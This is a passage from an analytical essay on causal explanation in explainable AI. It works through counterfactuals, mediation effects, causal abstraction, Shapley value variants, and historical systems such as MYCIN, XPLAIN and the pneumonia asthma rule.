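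Together, however, the studies show that the drug killed Mr A. Among 2,000 patients from the second study, half of them users, 28 would have died if none had taken the drug, judging by the trial. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have lived without the drug. Apart from sampling error, the probability of necessity is therefore 1. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how the drug works, but it does require both studies to represent the same population.

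Some experiments can also measure a counterfactual quantity directly. Researchers can ask patients whether they would choose the drug, record the answers and then assign treatment at random. The results for patients who wanted the drug but didn't get it show how people who would normally take it fare without it. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) study which counterfactual distributions physical procedures can sample in *Counterfactual Realizability*. Yang and Bareinboim (2025) build causal graphs around quantities that such experiments can measure in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*. These experiments still can't answer Alice's question, because it concerns both outcomes for the same person.

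### Total, direct and indirect effects

Jaimini and Sheth want a causal link to include three numbers: the total causal effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines all three, and the two natural effects are counterfactual.

Suppose that distraction can cause a collision directly, because the driver brakes late, or indirectly, through the mediator, a sudden lane change. The three effects compare average collision rates:

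- The **total effect** is the rate with distraction minus the rate without it.
- The **natural direct effect** is the increase in the rate if drivers are distracted but make only the lane changes they would have made while attentive.
- The **natural indirect effect** is the increase if drivers are attentive but make the lane changes they would have made while distracted.

With Y(a, M(b)) for the outcome when distraction is set to a and the mediator takes the value it would have had under b, and E for the average, the formulas are:

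total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The term Y(1, M(0)) describes a driver who is distracted but changes lanes as if attentive. To learn how the driver would have changed lanes if attentive, an experimenter would have to test the same driver twice in the same situation. Pearl therefore notes that ordinary experiments can't generally measure natural effects. A causal Bayesian network can be used to calculate natural effects from observational data if its causal graph is right and there are no hidden common causes.

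"Natural" distinguishes these effects from controlled ones, in which the experimenter sets the mediator to the same value for everyone. The controlled direct effect measures how much distraction still matters when nobody changes lanes, so it suits a device that holds every car in its lane. The natural direct effect would suit a device that blocks only the lane changes caused by distraction.

In their illustration, Jaimini and Sheth give a total effect of 12.51, a direct effect of 7.06 and an indirect effect of 10.68. They don't give units or say where the numbers come from. The direct and indirect effects add up to 17.74, which is 5.23 more than the total effect, but this isn't necessarily an arithmetic mistake.

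Natural direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose that distracted drivers always make a sudden lane change and attentive drivers never do. Distracted drivers also brake late, which is enough to cause a collision 20% of the time. The lane change is enough 10% of the time, independently. The natural direct effect of distraction is 20 percentage points and the natural indirect effect, through the lane change, is 10, but the total effect is 28. The sum is 2 points too high because it counts twice the 2% of cases in which either late braking or the lane change would have been enough.

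Direct and indirect effects can also add up to less than the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If the aspirin does nothing by itself, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. The two effects always add up to the total in linear models, where each cause contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. In general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment.

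Statisticians can make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by assigning the overlap to one of them. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes two ways to do this, which split the driving example into either 20 direct and 8 indirect or 18 direct and 10 indirect. For the figures from Jaimini and Sheth, the indirect effect is 5.45 under one split and 10.68 under the other. A causal knowledge graph that stores an "indirect effect" should therefore include its definition, or a reader could misjudge how much the mediator matters by a factor of about two.

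Jaimini and Sheth also match the three effects to the basic, direct and indirect causes that accident investigators should look for, according to a US mine safety manual. The match is doubtful because the stored effects would be averages over many trips, from which we can't determine what caused one accident.

### How well the names fit

The kind of question doesn't determine the knowledge needed to answer it, although Jaimini and Sheth pair context with intervention and domain with counterfactuals. For instance, a town could find the effect of ice cream sales without any context by closing its ice cream stands at random.

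The article's example of a context question is "What if the temperature was cold?" In the causal graph, nothing causes temperature and nothing confounds its effect on drownings. Seeing a cold day and making a day cold therefore give the same answer, a 2% chance of a drowning, which anyone could get by counting how many cold days had one. Asking what would happen if somebody changed the sales does need context.

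Many counterfactual questions need no expertise either. Anyone who has used a lamp knows it would have stayed off if nobody had pressed the switch. One of the article's domain questions is whether a lack of supervision near the pool caused a rise in drownings. A parent could ask that, although answering it might take someone who knows how lifeguards work.

Knowledge of the field helps with both interventions and counterfactuals, but different facts matter for each. To estimate the effect of an intervention without running an experiment, an analyst mainly needs to know what causes what, to adjust for the right variables. For a counterfactual about a single case, the analyst also needs to know how individual cases respond, for instance whether a phone call ever prevents a crash. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even an incomplete causal graph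 can narrow the range of possible answers to a counterfactual question.

Expertise may still leave part of the answer open. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating what experiments can usually test from the further assumption about individual cases, which the analyst has to choose. Domain explanations would benefit from the same practice. "The phone probably caused the crash" is more informative if the investigator also states the assumption that drivers who phone are otherwise no more likely to crash.

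Pearl's order ranks questions only by the information needed to answer them, so an answer to a higher-ranked question isn't necessarily a better explanation. A road authority deciding whether to resurface a highway needs to know how many collisions this would prevent, which is a question about intervention. Learning what caused last Saturday's crash would help it little, even though that counterfactual question is harder to answer.

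## Explaining the model and explaining the world

Pearl's three kinds of question apply to software as well as to highway collisions. An explanation can therefore be about either the model or the world, and in either case it can report an association, the effect of an intervention or a counterfactual, which makes six kinds of explanation.

### One loan application, six questions

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a bank whose customers rent safety deposit boxes if they have large savings. A model trained on past cases may learn to favour applicants who have a box.

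Suppose such a model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. It gives one point for every 1,000 of yearly income and 40 points for having a box. It approves applications with at least 70 points. In the world, repayment depends on income and savings, and the box makes no difference. Dana, an applicant, earns 50,000 and has no box, so the model gives Dana 50 points and the bank refuses the loan. Another lender then grants the loan, and Dana fails to repay it.

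| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Do applicants with a box get higher scores? *Yes.* | Do scores rise if someone changes "no box" to "box" in the files? *Yes, by 40 points.* | Would the model have approved Dana's application if the file had said "box"? *Yes, with 90 points.* |
| **The world** | Do customers with a box repay more often? *Yes.* | Would more customers repay if the bank gave everyone a box? *No.* | Would Dana have repaid the loan if Dana had rented a box? *No.* |

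The rows match on association and differ on everything else. Anyone with access to the program can answer the questions about the model by running it, but the questions about the world require knowledge of borrowers that the program can't provide.

For this model, the intervention and the counterfactual are almost the same question. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so it has no unobserved factors to reconstruct, and one run with an edited file answers both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the two separately for language models. The intervention question is how the output changes if a user changes the prompt, and the counterfactual question is whether the output of this particular run would have been different with the other prompt. The answers can differ because a language model picks words partly at random. The two questions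 differ much more when they are about the world, because nobody can rerun Dana's year.

Some questions involve both rows. "What would happen to Dana's score if Dana saved more?" is about a change in Dana's life and its effect on the model's output. Savings are not an input to this model, but if Dana saved more, Dana might rent a box, and the score would jump. Beckers argues that people can explain a model's behaviour without a causal model of the world but need one to act on the explanation, because changing one thing about a person may change others. Advice to rejected applicants depends on such mixed questions.

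If we go by their questions about the car crash, Jaimini and Sheth's statistical, context and domain explanations run from left to right along the world row. But their criticism of LIME and SHAP concerns the model row, and moving right along one row doesn't improve an explanation in the other. Their alternative definition of domain explanation, as accounting for the results of a machine learning model, would put it in the model row or across both rows. The levels that Karim and colleagues propose run along the model row because they concern a classifier.

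Moving from statistics to causes therefore changes the column and moving from the algorithm to the field changes the row, but Jaimini and Sheth present the two moves as a single progression.

### Experiments on the model

A program is itself a causal system. Its inputs produce intermediate values, which produce the output, and an experimenter can change an input or an intermediate value and observe the effect.

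Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, recount two simple experiments of this kind. In one, researchers gave a commercial skin cancer classifier the same pictures with and without violet highlighting, and the highlighting changed how likely the classifier was to label a lesion as cancer. In the other, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", then as a "monocular" after somebody crudely recoloured the skin light beige. Neither experiment required a causal model of cancer or thermometers, although researchers needed some knowledge of the world to suspect that highlighting and skin colour might affect the labels.

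Experimenters can also change values inside a network. In activation patching, they record an internal value while the network processes one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes. *Causality is Key* classifies this as an intervention, along with ablation, which removes part of the network.

A list of every such effect in a large network would be as unreadable as a printout of its weights, so researchers look for a simpler causal model that summarises the effects.

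### Causal abstraction

A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding changes to both always have corresponding results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. A person or a network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs have the same relation. The answer is yes for two stars and two circles. It is also yes for a star with a circle and a square with a triangle, because the objects differ within both pairs. The answer is no for two stars and a circle with a square.

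An obvious algorithm is to check whether the first two objects match, check whether the last two match, and compare the results. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that does this. It has four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. Each unit holds one number. In the first layer, one unit holds x₁ − x₂ and another holds x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by zero. Both units hold zero if the first two objects match, and one is positive otherwise, so the pair corresponds to the algorithm's first step.

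To test the correspondence, an experimenter can swap values between runs:

1. Run the network on two stars and a circle with a square. The answer should be no.
2. Run it on an input whose first pair is a star with a circle, and record the values of the two units.
3. Run the first input again, but insert the recorded values into those units.

The algorithm predicts that the answer will now be yes, because it compares "different" with "different". If the network also answers yes, and all other swaps of this kind match the algorithm's predictions too, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, for every permitted change i to the network:

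τ(result of the network after change i) = result of the algorithm after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. This test is stricter than checking answers, because a network that had memorised the right answer for every combination would always answer correctly, but the swaps would normally fail.

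An algorithm's variables are harder to locate in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, researchers could not match the variables to particular groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the coordinates so that each variable corresponded to a direction across many units.

Geiger and colleagues assume that explaining a system by its computation is a form of causal explanation, though some philosophers reject this. On this view, saying that a network uses a particular algorithm means saying which of its parts make a difference and what would happen if they changed. If this is right, a description of the computation can answer questions in all three columns of the model row, and a call for causal explanation does not by itself justify looking beyond the algorithm.

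#### When the translation does the work

The weak point of causal abstraction is the translation. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), nearly any neural network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. In the paper's experiments, complex enough translations matched networks to algorithms almost perfectly, even when the networks couldn't do the task.

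Suppose that a layer still contains all the information about the four objects. A complicated translation can recover the objects from the layer and compute whether the first two match, so that the result looks like a value the network had computed. The paper also cites earlier findings that several different algorithms can match the same network, in which case other algorithms would pass the same test as the one the network is said to use.

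Researchers could allow only linear translations, such as the rotation above. Much of the work on language models does this, apparently with success. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store information in a form that no linear translation captures, so the restriction would miss real structure in them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that is stored this way.

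They prefer to accept that the network implements the algorithm even when the translation is bizarre, because the translation still gives the experimenter real control over the network. But they deny that every true statement of this sort is a good explanation. A good explanation also predicts what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the translation. A child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the algorithm above should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which causal variables found with linear translations helped predict how well language models would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency is unfamiliar.

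This seems right, but it makes causal abstraction more demanding in practice. Successful swaps on familiar inputs don't explain much on their own, so anyone who reports them should also say which translations they allowed and how well the algorithm predicted new cases.

### A causal model from predictions alone

An outside auditor may have no access to the network and no way of editing its inputs. Sani and colleagues propose a method that needs only the model's predictions and a set of labels that people understand, such as the wing shape of each bird in a collection of photographs. An existing algorithm called FCI tests which of these variables remain correlated once others are taken into account, and draws the causal graphs that fit. The only causal knowledge it receives in advance is that a prediction can't change what is in the picture. For each feature, there are four possible results:

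- An arrow from the feature to the prediction means that the feature is a cause of the prediction.
- A double-headed arrow means that the two have a hidden common cause.
- An arrow that starts with a small circle means that the data can't rule out either possibility.
- No link means that the feature and the prediction are independent, at least after allowing for some of the other features.

The researchers first tried this on artificial images where they knew the answer. The correct response depended on whether an image contained vertical bars or circles, and circles also made rectangles more likely. They trained a network to 81% accuracy, then left circles out of the list of features. The network's predictions were correlated with rectangles, but FCI correctly attributed the correlation to a hidden common cause and identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the predictions.

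They trained a network to sort real photographs of birds into nine groups and repeated the analysis on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes of the network's predictions. LIME and SHAP mostly highlighted the bird's body, but highlighting can't separate wing shape from wing pattern because both are in the same part of the picture.

The same method applied to 239 chest X-rays picked out three findings, including fluid around the lungs, as likely causes of a network's pneumonia predictions. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring, but the evidence is weak. They chose comparison images whose radiology reports mentioned no findings, so any finding in this dataset was a sign of pneumonia. On some resampled versions of the data, FCI also couldn't exclude a hidden common cause.

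Nobody knows the true causes of the predictions in the bird and X-ray examples, so the results are hard to check. Sani and colleagues suggest making realistic edits to the images, such as adding fluid to an X-ray of a healthy lung, to see whether the prediction changes. Their graphs also contain both rows of the grid, since an arrow from wing shape to the prediction is a claim about the network and a link between wing shape and tail shape is a claim about birds.

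### What a feature score measures

SHAP's numbers depend on a choice about the world, even though SHAP seems to explain only the model. Suppose a bank's model outputs a customer's savings, x₁, and ignores a second input, x₂. Both inputs are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a customer with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, which is 1 above the average output of 0. SHAP divides this difference between the two inputs.

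The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, in both orders. If x₁ comes first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, the method has to fill in the missing savings somehow:

- **Conditioning** uses customers who resemble this one. Among those with x₂ = 1, savings average 0.8, so x₂ moves the expected output from 0 to 0.8 and x₁ adds the remaining 0.2.
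- **Independent sampling** draws the savings from all customers, whatever their x₂. The expected output stays at 0, and x₁ adds the whole 1.

The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over the two orders. With conditioning:

value of x₁ = ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6

value of x₂ = ½ × (0 + 0.8) = 0.4

With independent sampling, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes filling in the missing value by asking what would happen if somebody set x₂ to 1 in the world. If x₂ is income, and the whole correlation arises because income causes savings, average savings would rise to 0.8. If x₂ is spending on safety deposit boxes, which results from savings, setting it to 1 would leave savings unchanged.

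| How the method fills in missing savings | Expected output when only x₂ is known | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Independent sampling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World causes, x₂ causes x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| World causes, x₂ doesn't cause x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model, the data and the customer are the same in every row.

#### True to the model or true to the data

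Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent sampling. They distinguish a customer's real features from the values entered into the program. Income and savings are correlated among real customers, but an experimenter can change the income entry and leave the savings entry alone. The entries cause the output, so an entry that the program ignores should get an attribution of zero. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning and treated independent sampling as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right method, and that attempts to replace it with more accurate conditioning make SHAP worse.

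The case for conditioning is that independent sampling tests the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as enormous savings with no income. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, points out that the model was not trained on such cases and that its output for them has little practical relevance. This doesn't matter for a model that simply outputs savings, but a complex model may give erratic outputs for strange inputs, which then affect the explanation for an ordinary customer.

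Heskes and colleagues object to both methods. In one of their examples, a model that predicts bicycle rentals receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature. Independent sampling gives the same explanation for a 13°C day in autumn and a 13°C day in winter, although 13°C is unusually cool for autumn and unusually warm for winter. Conditioning reflects the link between season and temperature, but it gives the same numbers regardless of which causes the other. Even someone who knows the causes must still choose how to divide the credit. Heskes and colleagues discuss a variant that gives a root cause full credit for its indirect effect. Under this variant, if income causes savings, income would get 0.8 and savings only 0.2.

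In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between conditioning and independent sampling depends on the purpose, and they illustrate this with two experiments. The first used a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and then replaced them one by one with the average, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent sampling than when it came from conditioning. This is to be expected, because independent sampling measures the effect of changing one input while leaving the others alone. The result doesn't show that applicants could change those things about themselves one at a time.

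In the second experiment, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a type of model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes than independent sampling, because it gave some credit to genes the model had left out. But independent sampling also recovered more of them when the researchers switched to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That approach took seconds, while conditioning took six hours.

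Conditioning can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues found that it gave body mass index some credit in a mortality model that did not use it, because the index correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. The same approach could reveal that a lender's model tracks a sensitive characteristic the lender had deliberately removed.

However, an explanation that is "true to the data" may not reflect the causes. In the savings example, conditioning gives x₂ a value of 0.4 whether it is a cause of savings, an effect of them or neither. *FADO* (2026) notes more generally that both methods explain the trained model, and that neither identifies the causal model that generated the data. Even the causal values of Heskes and colleagues explain the model's output, since they take the causal graph of the world as given and show how the output would respond to changes in the world. The bank couldn't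 learn from any of the three methods whether savings make people repay.

The dispute is still open. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the treatment of missing inputs is often the most consequential choice in this kind of explanation. The paper cites a catalogue of four different "Shapley values" for models. A reader who sees "income: 0.4" can't interpret the number without knowing which Shapley value it is.

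### Does explanation require the true causal model?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes a much broader claim, namely that all of explainable AI is "causality in disguise". The argument rests on six questions, which Karimi groups by subject and matches to Pearl's three kinds:

| Subject | Questions | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | Association |
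| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it have differed with another input? | Counterfactual |

Each subject has only one kind of question here, so much of the six-cell grid is missing. One missing question is whether Dana would have repaid with a higher income, which is a counterfactual about the world. "What underlying factors generate the data?" is also an odd example of a question about association, because the same data can come from different causes.

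Karimi then states two theorems. Under the sufficiency theorem, anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. Under the necessity theorem, a causal model that differs from the true one, either in an equation or in the probabilities of the unobserved factors, gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the questions.

Much of this follows from how Karimi sets up the problem. Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches the true causal model's prediction. The sufficiency theorem is therefore close to the tautology that the true causal model's predictions match themselves.

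The necessity theorem also assumes that any two different causal models yield different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem then follows because a false causal model differs from the true one, so it yields a different answer to at least one question, and that answer is wrong by definition.

The assumption is doubtful. In the coin example, patients with U = 0 recover only with a drug and patients with U = 1 recover only without it. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the equation changes, but every answer about drugs and recoveries stays the same, because the coin is fair and nobody observes it. The six questions distinguish the two versions only if a correct answer about "underlying factors" must also reproduce the hidden labels. In that case, Karimi's definition of a correct answer already includes the true causal model, which leaves little to prove.

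The assumption is more plausible for other pairs. Karimi mentions causal graphs that fit the same observations but differ in the direction of an arrow, and an intervention would tell them apart. But even then, the theorem only concerns people who want answers to all six questions. To find out whether a box would have changed the decision about Dana, the bank just has to edit the file and run the program. Its staff could be completely wrong about why people repay loans and still get the right answer.

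The distinction between the model and the world also matters most here. In the text, Karimi assigns questions about the data to the world's causal model and questions about the architecture to the AI model's own. The theorems, however, refer to a single causal model of the process that generated the data, and the full proof includes a neural network's hidden layers among its variables. One causal model could cover both borrowers and software, but we would still need the part about the program to learn that it gives 40 points for a box, and the part about borrowers to learn that boxes have no effect on repayment.

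According to the proof, hidden confounders can also make it impossible to tell how a model turns inputs into outputs. This is a serious problem for someone who has only records of past decisions, but not for someone who can run the program, because the output depends only on the input and perhaps on some random numbers. Sani and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, whose predictions are a fixed function of the pixels.

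Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems define an ideal. In machine learning, the Bayes optimal classifier has the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Researchers hardly ever have it, but it is what they try to approximate. The true causal model would play the same role for explanations and give the field a standard for comparing its many methods.

An ideal of this kind is useful if people can tell whether they are getting closer to it. They can tell whether a classifier is improving by counting its errors on new cases, and they can test a causal claim about a program by changing its inputs or internal values. But no experiment can show both what happened to Dana and what would have happened otherwise, so for some claims about the world, researchers may be unable to tell which of two causal models is closer to the truth.

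Karimi concedes two points that bring this position closer to that of its critics. First, how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's goal, and correlations may be enough for someone looking only for patterns or biases. Second, even a perfect causal model of individual pixels would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they understand. The true causal model is therefore sufficient for an explanation only in Karimi's technical sense that it gives a correct answer, even if no user could follow it.

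## The argument that describing the algorithm is not enough

Jaimini and Sheth assert that users need more than a description of the algorithm, but they don't set out an argument for it. The case for their view rests on four premises:

1. People ask for an explanation because they want to judge an output or act on it.
2. To do that, they need to know why the output should hold in the world.
3. A description of the computation does not contain that reason.
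4. Causal knowledge of the field does contain it.

If all four are true, the doctor looking at the high diabetes score needs to hear about insulin, and even a readable description of the program's calculations won't be enough.

### What people are asking for

Many people want an explanation for a purpose other than deciding whether to act on an output. Zednik (2019) gives the example of a bank's loan-risk program in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. The teller who types in an application needs to know that the date of birth starts with the year. The engineer who maintains the program needs to know which internal values affect the score. An inspector wants to find out whether the program penalises people born abroad. Only the employee who grants or refuses the loan has to decide whether to act on a particular score.

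*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) separates four tasks: exposing a model's mechanism, making an output understandable, finding stable patterns in the model's behaviour, and justifying its use in a given setting. Success at one doesn't count as success at another.

Even people who have to act on an output ask different kinds of questions. In 1979, Swartout recorded medical students and fellows trying out a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug (*XPLAIN*, 1983). Some asked for a justification, such as why the program recommended temporarily lowering a dose. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.) Others didn't understand what the program was asking them, such as whether kidney function counts as "stable" if it is abnormal but not changing. Some also asked about the method, such as how the program had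 calculated a target amount. The person who asked this had expected a higher figure, so a question about the computation can also be a way of judging the output.

The premise therefore holds for people who must accept or reject an output, but not for the teller or the engineer, so the argument can't show that every explanation should include causal knowledge.

### Why the reason matters

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A doctor can follow this rule without knowing the reason for it. If the program's advice has proved accurate, the doctor may not feel the need for one, just as patients take drugs without knowing how they work.

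Clancey (1982) explains in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rule exists because the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Someone who knows this can tell when to break the rule. If a child had a life-threatening infection that no other available drug would cure, stained teeth would be the lesser harm. Clancey notes that experts break rules in unusual cases because they can reason about the reasons for them. A track record is less helpful in such cases, since it comes mostly from ordinary ones.

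But the doctor doesn't need the full reason. Repeatedly asking why tetracycline stains teeth soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding, and most people are satisfied long before that. How much a user needs to know depends on which exceptions they may have to recognise.

### What a program's trace leaves out

MYCIN could explain itself in a limited way. When it asked a question, the doctor could type "WHY". In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. It answered the first WHY by saying that this would help determine whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. It answered a second by saying that this would help determine whether the patient had received steroids. After a third, it printed the rule that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, there is evidence for *E. coli*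 with a strength of 0.4, and weaker evidence for two other kinds of bacteria.

The doctor has now seen the whole chain of rules but still doesn't know what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. Typing WHY again would not have produced this explanation, because nobody had put it into the program. The command only looked up which rule needed the requested fact and what that rule would conclude.

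Clancey discovered the gap while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The students needed reasons in order to remember the rules. Doctors often couldn't give reasons even for rules they followed themselves, or gave them slowly and tentatively. According to Clancey, the steps between a rule's "if" and its "then" are generally the same for every patient, so nobody has to go through them to reach the right conclusion. Wallis and Shortliffe cite a MYCIN rule that recommends two antibiotics together but omits the fact that they reinforce each other against a serious infection.

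Swartout found the same gap in the digitalis program, which could translate its own code into English. The translation included the rule that if a patient's calcium level was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but not the reason for it. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, so together they can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

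Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that writes the dosing program and keeps a record of its reasons:

1. A developer gives XPLAIN causal facts about the heart, along with general principles. One principle is to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes the drug's dangerous effects worse.
2. XPLAIN searches the causal facts for conditions that fit the principle. It finds high calcium and low potassium.
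3. For each condition, it writes an instruction to check for it and lower the dose, and records the facts and the principle behind the instruction.

If a doctor asks why the finished program prompts for a patient's potassium level, the program can explain the danger of combining low potassium with digitalis.

XPLAIN is a counterexample to the premise that a computation doesn't contain the reasons for its output. XPLAIN used causal facts about the heart to write the program, so its causal account of the heart is also a faithful account of the program. Jaimini and Sheth use "domain explanation" for both explaining a program's results and explaining causes in the field, and XPLAIN's account does both.

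They don't usually coincide in a trained model, because nobody derives its weights from facts about the heart. A language model may have learned from textbooks that tetracycline stains teeth, and it may use this claim when it answers a question. A good description of its computation would then mention the claim, but it would show only that the model relied on it, not that it is true. The same is true of XPLAIN, whose causal facts are only as good as the developer's knowledge. A more defensible version of the premise is that a description of a computation can include the reasons a program used, but not the evidence that they are good reasons.

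### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients.

Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each feature. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing gives 0.5.

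The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data. Those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

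If a hospital had used the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die to decide whom to admit, it would have sent those patients home without the treatment that made the rule true. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care, and that 30% of those with asthma would die at home. A model that learns the 5% figure has learned a real association, but the hospital needs the 30% figure to know the effect of sending these patients home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would have received the same care.

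The readable rule showed what the model had learned, but it did not include intensive care. People needed to know how hospitals treat patients with asthma to understand why the rule would be dangerous. This is good evidence that a description of the computation can leave out a reason that matters. However, people also needed to read the rule, because a doctor who knew only that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would not have known that the model counted asthma in the patient's favour.

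The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could correct it by changing one weight.

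Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a type of model that is both readable and accurate:

risk score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to the score. Age, for example, contributes −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those 85 and over. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model has 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor can look through all of it. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method.

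The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and an expert can delete that term or redraw it. The model showed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate before editing the model. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based method of the 1990s had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns.

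Understanding the model sometimes requires knowing how the hospital kept its records rather than knowing medicine. The curve for heart rate looks strange because 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. In this dataset, 0 means that staff didn't measure the rate or assumed it was normal.

### Looking out at the world

Zednik turns the point about missing reasons into a general account, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's work on explaining information-processing systems such as human vision. People can ask what a model does, why it does that, how it does it and where in the hardware this happens. Answering the how and where questions requires looking inside the model, while answering the why questions requires looking at the environment in which the model learned or in which people use it.

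A well-known story, which Zednik considers probably apocryphal, illustrates this. A neural network learned to tell photographs of enemy tanks from those of friendly ones. The friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Its answers were correct only because the weather happened to match the type of tank.

In this account, a regularity in the environment is enough to answer a "why" question. "Clouds go with enemy tanks in these pictures" would count as a statistical explanation for Jaimini and Sheth, and it involves no causal link between clouds and tanks. People also need to know which regularity the network uses. Zednik suggests finding out with heat maps, which come from inspecting the model, so studying the environment doesn't replace studying the model.

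In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion. They imagine Alice, whose email program has just marked a message as spam, and list seven questions she might ask. They argue that existing explanation methods address only one of these, which is how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. The methods do this by approximating the filter with a simpler function of features that Alice understands. These methods don't tell her what makes an email spam, which is a question about the world.

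Renftle and colleagues also point out that popular methods score a model's inputs without any information about how people created the model. This information was crucial in the pneumonia case, where intensive care explained why training had produced the asthma rule. Causal knowledge of the world can therefore help explain a model by explaining the data that shaped it.

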